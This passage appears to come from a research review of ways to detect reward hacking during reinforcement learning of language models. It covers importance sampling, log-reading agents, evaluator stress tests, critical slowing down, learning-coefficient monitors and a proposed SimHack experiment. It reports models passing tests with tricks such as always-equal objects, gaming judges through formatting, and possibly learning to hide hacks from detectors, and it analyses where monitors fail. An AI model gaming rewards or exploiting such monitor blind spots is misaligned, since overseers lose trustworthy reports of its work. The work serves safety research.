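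The average exploit rate passed 10% between checkpoints 44 and 76, so a prediction at step 14 came at least 30 steps earlier. But EleutherAI describes the task as unrealistically easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from a control model trained on unrelated data, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model trained on exploits from one that was not. Only two negatives came from the exploit-trained model, and a random ranking would place both below that model's six positives one time in 28.

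The published comparison also omits the trend in directly sampled exploit rates. Direct sampling had already found exploits at checkpoint 1, in about 10,000 attempts. Importance sampling is more useful for complicated exploits. For four such types, direct sampling found nothing until checkpoint 25, but the importance-sampling estimates were above zero before then. At checkpoint 25, the estimate for these types was 0.081%, close to the directly sampled rate of 0.099%.

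The method needs less advance knowledge than PRIME because the donor's training examples only have to resemble the exploits of interest. In this experiment, however, the donor trained on the same exploit types that the researchers were trying to predict.

### Early hacks can be accidental

EleutherAI also searched the reasoning that came before successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such words for three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6, 62.5% of 56 at checkpoint 15, and 16.7% of 192 at checkpoint 44. Most of the early exploits seemed to come from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code.

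A word search can miss a plan that uses other words, and the model had trained on exploits. Still, the PRIME experiment suggests the same conclusion. In one example, the model at step 40 returned an object that compares equal to anything and wrote that this would ensure equality with the target. By step 140, it wrote that the same trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. The share of hacks in the fixed set that the model's reasoning treated as correct solutions fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200.

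The answers about correctness had passed their threshold at step 27, when the model presumably still mistook most hacks for correct solutions. This could happen because the scoring instructions reward a clear and well-justified judgement but do not tell the scorer to check whether it is right.

A model may come to understand an exploit only after its first hacks, but before it hacks often. It would first produce the exploit by accident, training would make the exploit more common, and the model would learn to recognise it along the way. In that case, a monitor that looks for plans to cheat would miss the first hacks, and the only earlier sign might be a small probability of producing the exploit.

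### Reading the training log

Both methods described so far depend on examples of exploits. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that has to discover the exploit itself. It reads the log of a CHERRL training run, which contains the prompts, answers, proxy scores and grading criteria, but it does not see the separate bonus that reveals when the policy is exploiting the judge. The agent compares answers from early and late in training, forms a hypothesis about which feature of the answers has changed, measures how common that feature is at different steps, and narrows down when it began to rise sharply.

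The best version of the agent found the hacking in all six runs where it occurred, and its onset dates were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from one run in which the policy gradually adopted a set format. The agent dated that onset at step 383, which was 82 steps after the reference date but within the range that different thresholds gave. Each analysis cost about five cents. General coding agents also found the hacking in all six runs but dated it less accurately.

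A simpler monitor did much worse. It read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, judged each step separately, and missed hacking in three of the six runs. Giving it the proxy scores did not help. An answer that ends with a polite offer of more help looks harmless, and the problem becomes clear only when nearly every high-scoring answer ends that way.

The agent's dates don't measure lead time because it reads the complete log after training. Placing the onset at step 86 when the reference is step 91 does not mean it gave five steps of warning. When the agent could investigate only a limited amount of the log, it often dated the onset near the end of the run, where the shortcut was most obvious. A live version would have no later answers for comparison. All six test runs contained hacking, so the evaluation can't provide a false-alarm rate. CHERRL's two runs without hacking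 could be used to measure one.

### Stress-testing the judge

Another approach is to change an answer in a way that should not affect its quality and see whether the score changes. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, do this for language models by altering an answer's format, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points, while keeping its meaning. They separately alter the content while keeping the format. If D is the average drop in score after changes of format and C is the average drop after changes of content, their test statistic is approximately

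D/(D + C).

A statistic above 0.6 suggests that too much of the answer's score comes from its format. In one of the paper's examples, people rated a clear summary 7.9 out of 10 and the judge rated it 8.1. D was 0.08 and C was 0.15, so the statistic was 0.35. People rated another summary, which was repetitive but full of headings and bullet points, 5.1, and the judge rated it 8.2. D was 0.31 and C was −0.12, which makes the statistic about 1.6, although the paper describes it as lying between 0 and 1.

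The full system combines this test with two other detectors. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and people's, and the other looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. On 1,200 pairs of responses rated by people, the headline precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is 74.2%, and the recall (the share of cases caught) is 78.6%. These match the figures for the best single combination of task and judge, so they are probably not overall averages. A separate breakdown gives the full system a recall of 75.2% and a precision of 71.7%, which would mean that more than a quarter of its alarms are false. In 15 simpler reinforcement learning environments, where the test alters things like the simulated physics, precision was 78.4% and recall 81.7%.

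The alarm reportedly came a median of three checkpoints, out of ten, before people began to prefer the model's answers less than half the time. It gave warning before a visible loss of quality, but the policy may already have been exploiting the judge when the alarm came.

In the experiment with a reported alarm time, the alarm came from the detector that tracks how well GPT-4's scores agree with human scores. The correlation between them fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over training, and the detector raised the alarm at the fourth checkpoint. The paper describes the live system as needing no new human labels after calibration, but this correlation can't be calculated without human scores. The detector therefore comes close to measuring the true reward directly.

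The format test works only for the weaknesses it targets. It caught 76.4% of exploits that relied on format, but only 11.7% to 18.3% of those that did not, such as invented citations and confident falsehoods. Detecting code that overrides its own tests would require a different kind of change, such as running the code against a protected copy of the tests, which would again amount to measuring the true reward.

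### Why some tipping points give warning

Ecologists and climate scientists look for warnings that do not depend on knowing what will change. A stable system returns to its usual state after a small disturbance. Near some tipping points, the force that brings it back weakens and it recovers more slowly, an effect called critical slowing down.

Suppose a system's distance x from its stable state shrinks at the rate kx while random disturbances of strength σ keep pushing it away. The variance of x is then σ²/(2k), and its autocorrelation, the correlation between x now and x one unit of time later, is e^(−k). If k falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance grows tenfold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. An observer can measure both without knowing what happens after the tipping point.

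The warning appears because the valley holding the system in place flattens. A jump between two separate valleys, which physicists call a first-order transition, need not involve any flattening. *Early Warning Signals For Capabilities During Training*, a post about detecting such changes in neural networks, explains that each valley can keep its curvature until the other becomes more favourable. The posterior's move from the pentagon to the hexagon in the toy network is similar, because more data change which solution has more weight without changing the shape of the expected loss around the pentagon.

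This makes it harder to predict a switch to an exploit. If hacking begins with a jump between separate solutions, as in the clearest case in singular learning theory, there may be no slowing down to detect. If it begins with amplification, the hack rate grows slowly from the start and has no stable state to lose. With a fixed reward, the regret landscape doesn't change during training, so something else, such as the model's growing skill, would have to weaken whatever was keeping the hack rate low.

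The post accompanies a preprint by Hennick and Corlouer, *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, which applies the idea to losses. They record the loss on each of a set of test examples over a sliding window of training steps, compute the covariance matrix of these losses, and take the variance of its eigenvalues. If four examples fluctuate independently and equally, the eigenvalues might all be 1, and their variance is 0. If all four move together, the eigenvalues become 4, 0, 0 and 0, and their variance is 3. They prove that this variance gives early warning of second-order transitions, in which the valley flattens.

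The researchers tested the signal on known transitions they could reproduce, in deep linear networks, grokking, induction heads and emergent misalignment. None involved reward hacking. The post reports that the signal worked in all four settings, including on a change in deep linear networks that it classes as first-order. During that change, the losses began to move together before the network had moved far in the new direction. The post also warns that a badly chosen set of examples can miss a change completely. One reader asked whether the signal would also rise when a model learns a skill gradually, which would make it a poor sign of a phase transition.

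### A reported warning before reward hacking

Chauhan (2025), in *Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming*, looks for critical slowing down in the hack rate itself. This personal research report compares four ways of rewarding a model on mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. For each level, Chauhan removes the long-term trend from the hack rate, computes the autocorrelation of what remains in a sliding window, and issues a warning when the autocorrelation exceeds 0.7.

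| Reward | Levels where hacking began | Recall | Average lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 3 of 5 | 0.33 | 700 |
| Individual reasoning steps | 1 of 5 | 1.00 | 2,600 |
| Fixed mixture | 3 of 5 | 1.00 | 1,833 |
| Mixture adapted to difficulty | 1 of 5 | 1.00 | 2,800 |

Overall, the warnings caught six of eight onsets, with a precision of 1.00 throughout and no false alarms in the 12 cases without hacking. With only 12 such cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%. The recall of 0.33 applies only to rewards for final answers, but hacking began earliest under those rewards, and a warning would matter most there.

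It is unclear whether these are real measurements. The only real training run that Chauhan identifies for this comparison lasted 50 steps with one random seed, and it supplied figures for reward variance. The onsets occur between steps 1,100 and 8,000, so none can come from that run. The longest runs in Chauhan's other experiments lasted 3,000 steps, and three of the eight onsets come later than that. Chauhan does not say whether the hack-rate curves are wholly or partly simulated, and gives no code or data that would settle it. If they come from a simulation with a built-in tipping point, the warnings show only that the method can detect that tipping point.

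Random sampling error would make the method difficult to use on a real run. If a model hacks 1% of the time and each measurement uses 256 outputs, sampling alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. These errors are independent from one step to the next, so they pull the measured autocorrelation towards zero. Even if the underlying fluctuations had an autocorrelation of 0.9, they would need a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, more than the hack rate itself, for the measured value to reach 0.7.

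Later in the rise, the opposite error becomes likely. If the hack rate climbs steeply and the trend line doesn't follow it exactly, neighbouring measurements will tend to lie on the same side of the line, so their autocorrelation will be high even under simple amplification. Rising variance is no more specific, since the sampling variance of a hack rate grows almost fiftyfold as the rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, whatever the cause.

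A proper test would apply the 0.7 threshold, unchanged, to real runs with and without hacking. The SimHack runs would be a good start because there are many of them and their onsets vary widely.

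## Could a learning-coefficient monitor catch hacking in a real training run?

Suppose a developer estimates the LLC throughout a training run and sets an alarm for sudden jumps in λ̂. The run contains 50 jumps, and one of them marks the start of an exploit. The alarm goes off for 90% of exploit jumps and for 80% of benign ones, because honest learning moves λ̂ too. On average, that gives 0.9 correct alarms and 39.2 false ones, so about 2% of the alarms are right, which is about as good as picking a jump at random.

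These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for reward hacking, but they show that reducing false alarms would help most. Even if the alarm caught every exploit, it would be right only 2.5% of the time. If it went off for 5% of benign jumps instead of 80%, it would be right 27% of the time without catching any more exploits. For half of the alarms to be right, it would have to go off for less than 2% of benign jumps.

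### Does the estimate move first?

Even an accurate monitor is of little use if it detects hacking late. In the gridworld experiments, Elliott and colleagues saw λ̂ rise while regret fell, but their results do not show that the rise came first. In the transformers that moved from ridge regression to memorization, the clearest spikes in λ̂ came at about the step where the network changed method. λ̂ did peak before grokking, but ordinary curvature also peaked before it.

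Elliott and colleagues could also describe the timing of one transition without using λ̂. They fitted the number of gradient steps before the agent began to head for the corner with

−180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1/(1 − γ),

where α is the share of mazes with the cheese placed at random and γ is the discount rate. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, this gives about 988 steps. The formula was within 9.1% of every observed value, although they fitted it to those same values. A geometric warning would have to improve on simple predictions like this one.

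The estimate would also arrive late, because training continues while it is computed. A developer can run several sampling chains in parallel, but the steps within each chain must run in sequence. In the gridworld, each chain took about an hour and the whole training run took about three. Even with a separate GPU for every chain, the estimate for a checkpoint would arrive about 2,700 gradient steps after that checkpoint.

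This problem is worse for language models. In the SimHack experiments, the 4-billion-parameter runs with the self-written checking function averaged 193 training steps. Even a short sampling chain for estimating the learning coefficient has about 300 steps, so if each took as long as a training step, the first estimate would arrive after an average run had ended. Smaller batches would speed up the sampling but add noise to the estimate.

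### Rare exploits and small updates

As a rough guide, the formula for quadratic losses suggests that an exploit that works on only a few prompts would add little to an estimate for the whole model. With the values Elliott and colleagues used (nβ = 1,000 and a localization strength of 200), a direction of curvature 1 adds 0.42 to the estimate. If the same direction matters for only 1% of prompts, its average curvature is 0.01 and it adds 0.024.

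An exploit that depended on 100 such directions would therefore raise λ̂ by about 42 if it worked on every prompt, and by 2.4 if it worked on 1% of prompts. Sampling error in the checkpoint's own success rate can shift λ̂ by 16, as calculated earlier, which would hide the smaller increase.

A bounded reward also limits how large λ̂ can get. If regret can't exceed 1, the sampled policies can be at most 1 worse than the checkpoint on average, so λ̂ can't exceed nβ. With nβ = 1,000, the gridworld's final average of 329 means the sampled agents earned about 0.33 less reward than the checkpoints they started from. A language model could have a λ far above 1,000, and weakly localized estimates would then cluster near the limit. Raising nβ raises the limit but magnifies errors in the measured reward by the same factor.

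Many developers also don't train all of a model's weights. Deng and colleagues trained the SimHack models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to each layer. Estimating the learning coefficient by perturbing every weight would mostly measure directions in which training cannot move the model. Restricting the estimate to the adapter avoids this, but the adapter's own geometry changes during training.

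An adapter with 32 units on a 100 × 100 weight matrix has 6,400 parameters. Training usually starts with one of its two thin matrices set to zero. If the loss fixed the adapter's output exactly, only the 3,200 parameters of that matrix would be constrained at the start, and λ would be half that number, 1,600. Once the adapter used all 32 units, 32² = 1,024 directions would remain free, the other 5,376 would be constrained, and λ would be 2,688. This rise would occur whether the adapter had learned to program or to cheat.

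### What one checkpoint costs

The table lists the number of gradient evaluations, each on one batch of data. The short and long settings are the ends of the range Cullen and colleagues describe as typical.

| Computation | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|
| One λ̂ estimate, short settings (4 chains of 300 steps) | 1,200 |
| One λ̂ estimate, long settings (8 chains of 1,500 steps) | 12,000 |
| One λ̂ estimate in the gridworld (5 chains of 6,000 steps) | 30,000 |
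| The gridworld agent's whole training run | 8,138 |
| Average 4-billion-parameter run in SimHack | 193 |

Elliott and colleagues report that measuring each checkpoint took about 5 GPU-hours. They measured 18 checkpoints for each of 25 agents, which comes to about 2,250 GPU-hours. Training the agents took about 75 GPU-hours.

The average SimHack run in the table took about 49 GPU-hours, or about 15 GPU-minutes per step. If a sampling step took as much GPU time as a training step, one estimate with the short settings would take about 300 GPU-hours, six times as much as the training run itself. Reusing stored answers would save the GPU time needed to generate new ones, but it requires importance weights, which can become extreme.

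Checking outputs takes far less compute than estimating λ̂. Training already produces 256 answers at every step, and a developer only has to score them. With the compute needed for one short λ̂ estimate, the developer could instead generate about 307,000 answers. That would give a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that appears in only 0.001% of answers, if the checker could recognise it.

### The best case for geometry

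The main argument for a geometric monitor is that estimating λ̂ does not require a list of known exploits or a judge that can identify them. If a checker mistakes every hack for honest work, the measured hack rate stays at zero however many answers the developer samples. The most promising target is an exploit that earns the same proxy reward as honest work, because the reward curve stays level while λ may change.

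Geometry can also change while behaviour stays the same. Elliott and colleagues think λ̂ declines late in gridworld training because the model comes to represent the same policy more simply. Ji and colleagues hope such measurements could eventually show when and where a mechanism forms inside a model. If a model developed the parts of an exploit before using them, testing its outputs would not reveal them. No experiment has yet shown that λ̂ can detect an exploit at that stage.

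Another advantage is that ordinary training puts no pressure on the model to keep λ̂ steady. Deng and colleagues warn that adding a hack detector to the reward can teach a model to hide its hacking. A developer can avoid that by keeping λ̂ out of the reward, but this is also true of any other check.

Elliott and colleagues also argue that an early policy can work differently from a later one, rather than being a rougher version of it. In one of their runs, stopping at step 2,000 would have left an agent that headed for the corner instead of the cheese. Safety tests run before such a change may not describe the model after it. A developer could therefore use a jump in λ̂ as a signal to repeat those tests, whether or not the jump is an exploit.

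### Looking in a narrower place

Restricting the estimate to one component could make a small change easier to see. Elliott and colleagues suggest measuring individual layers of a reinforcement learning agent, as researchers have done for attention heads in language models. But monitoring more components increases the chance of a false alarm. If a developer monitored all 144 components of Pythia-1B and each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint, 76% of checkpoints would have at least one.

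A component's own estimate could also miss an exploit that combines existing skills, such as finding a test file and editing it. Ji and colleagues measured how much the change in predictions when two components move together exceeds the sum of the changes when each moves alone. These interaction terms tracked what happened when they switched off both components at once. An exploit might change the interactions without changing any component's own estimate, but Pythia-1B has 10,296 pairs to check.

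The other option is to restrict the data. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer on 16 × 16 grids in which occupied cells always formed a path from bottom to top. Most cells don't affect whether such a path exists, but they dominated the loss throughout training, so a measurement over all cells mostly showed how well the model matched the overall density. When they counted only the losses on cells that had to be occupied to complete a path, the measurement showed that sparser grids were better for learning about paths. The model did learn faster when they retrained it on more of these sparser grids.

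That measurement was a susceptibility, the response to a small change in the data that Wang and colleagues calculated for their reward model. To leading order, it is

χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L).

Here φ is the quantity of interest, L is the current training loss, L′ is the loss on the data that would gain weight, and Cov is the covariance across parameters sampled near the checkpoint.

In a second experiment, Hitchcock and colleagues trained a network to simulate colliding particles. A susceptibility changed sign at about the time the network learned to resolve collisions. A monitor needs a signal this specific, but this one gave no advance warning of the new ability. The researchers also had to choose a relevant physical quantity beforehand. A developer who restricts the data to prompts with a known loophole makes a similar choice and gives up much of the advantage of not needing a list of exploits.

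For reinforcement learning, Elliott and colleagues suggest varying the reward instead. A developer could estimate how the proxy regret would respond to a small shift from the proxy reward towards a trusted one. This response, the susceptibility, equals the variance of the proxy regret minus its covariance with the true regret. Near an honest policy, the two regrets should rise and fall together, so the susceptibility should be close to zero. If the policy relies on an exploit, changes that improve the proxy score may reduce the true one, which would make the covariance negative and the susceptibility larger than the variance.

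This signal could come late. Suppose the sampled changes move honest success by a typical 2 percentage points and the hack rate, independently, by x points. If honest answers succeed 80% of the time, each extra point of hacking raises the proxy score by 0.2 points and lowers the true score by 0.8. The covariance between the two scores is then 4 − 0.16x², which turns negative only when x exceeds 5. A hack rate that varies this much is already easy to find by sampling the model's outputs.

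A developer could also compute λ̂ on both the proxy and a trusted loss. The two estimates are comparable if the checkpoint is near a minimum of both losses, as an honest policy that solves every problem would be. After a switch to an exploit, the trusted estimate is usually not meaningful, because the checkpoint is no longer near a minimum of the trusted loss. A disagreement between the estimates would be informative, but a developer with a trusted loss could check for hacking more simply by scoring a few hundred answers with it.

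Susceptibilities may be more useful for explaining a change than for detecting one. Wang and colleagues used them to reweight their reward model's training data so that the model would rely less on style. After retraining, its accuracy fell by 44.1 percentage points on one group of safety questions where it should have preferred an answer to a refusal. The new weights were unusually low for 2,112 training pairs in which the worse response was a short refusal. Resetting those weights to normal reduced the fall to 13.3 points.

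Computing the susceptibilities for one checkpoint of the 9-billion-parameter model took about 2,000 GPU-hours. The resulting weights improved accuracy on the hardest questions by 14.2 points in the original model but only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, so developers may have to repeat the calculation for each model family.

### An experiment that could settle it

The SimHack environment suits a direct test because its loophole is easy to remove. A program earns 0.5 points if it compiles and another 3 if it passes either the full tests or the weaker check that creates the loophole. Deleting the weaker check fixes the reward and changes nothing else. Researchers could start pairs of runs from the same checkpoint, with the same random seed and problem order, using the original reward in one run and the fixed reward in the other.

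The repaired runs would control for ordinary learning, but they might contain no sudden change to compare with the exploit. Another set of runs should therefore reward a harmless feature that starts as rare as the exploit, and reward it as much, so its frequency should climb as steeply. In a further set, the researchers could hold back problems that need a new technique until late in training, to produce a real jump in ability. A useful monitor would not raise an alarm in either set. The theory gives no reason to expect that of a monitor based on λ̂ alone, unless exploits tend to differ in complexity from honest skills.

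The researchers would have to define the onset of hacking before the runs begin. SimHack's 50% threshold would be too late for a warning, so they should add a 1% threshold to test lead time. They should use half of the runs to set the alarm and the other half to test it.

If the monitor raised no false alarms in 60 test runs without an exploit, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such runs trigger it. Training the smaller SimHack model in 60 exploitable and 60 repaired runs would take about 1,600 GPU-hours. Estimating λ̂ at 20 checkpoints per run could take 160,000 GPU-hours, even with the short settings. It makes sense to start with a much smaller system, such as the multiplication network of Li, Pandey and Chen, where researchers can calculate the regret and hack rate exactly. If λ̂ fails to detect hacking there, the larger experiment would be hard to justify.

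The preconditioned sampler that performed best for Hitchcock and Hoogland is a reasonable choice. The researchers should repeat every estimate at several localization strengths (Cai used four) and report how much of each change the slope could explain. At the same checkpoints, they should record the hack rate, the gradient norm, and the output of an activation probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state. They could also check for the turn in update direction that Deng and colleagues found in hacking runs on mathematics problems.

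The hypothesis would gain support if λ̂ changed at the onset in the direction predicted beforehand, at every localization strength and by more than the slope could explain. The paired repaired runs would also have to show no similar change at the same steps. To work as an alarm, λ̂ would also have to change before the hack rate reached 1% and predict the onset better than the hack rate, the probe and the gradient norm combined.

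A similar jump in λ̂ in the harmless runs would be evidence against λ̂ as a sign of hacking, though the jump could still mark a change between solutions. The hypothesis itself would lose support if the direction of the change in λ̂ depended on the localization strength, if the gradient norm accounted for the whole change, or if a smooth rise in the exploit's log-odds predicted the onset without λ̂.

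If λ̂ changed only in the exploitable runs, but at the same time as the hack rate, the result would be consistent with the landscape hypothesis, but λ̂ would give no early warning. A flat λ̂ curve would count against the hypothesis only if the same estimator had detected the jump in honest ability, which would show that it was sensitive enough.

### What a training team can justify now

A jump in λ̂ is a good reason for a training team to inspect a run more closely, but not to stop it. The first priority is still to sample outputs and score them with tests that the model cannot edit. Recording the gradient norm takes almost no compute. Few teams would have enough compute to estimate λ̂ throughout a run, but frequent checkpoints let them return to a suspicious period later.

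Estimating λ̂ makes most sense at a few checkpoints around an unexplained event, such as a sudden rise in reward or a change in the style of high-scoring answers. If possible, the team should make the same estimates in a run with the suspected loophole closed. If λ̂ jumps, the team should compare outputs from before and after the jump, look for a behaviour that has become more common, and repeat the safety tests.

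Hacking can begin without setting off the alarm. In the example with 50 jumps, a jump that does not set off the alarm still has a 1% chance of being the exploit, down from 2% before the check. An exploit limited to a few prompts might not produce a visible jump.
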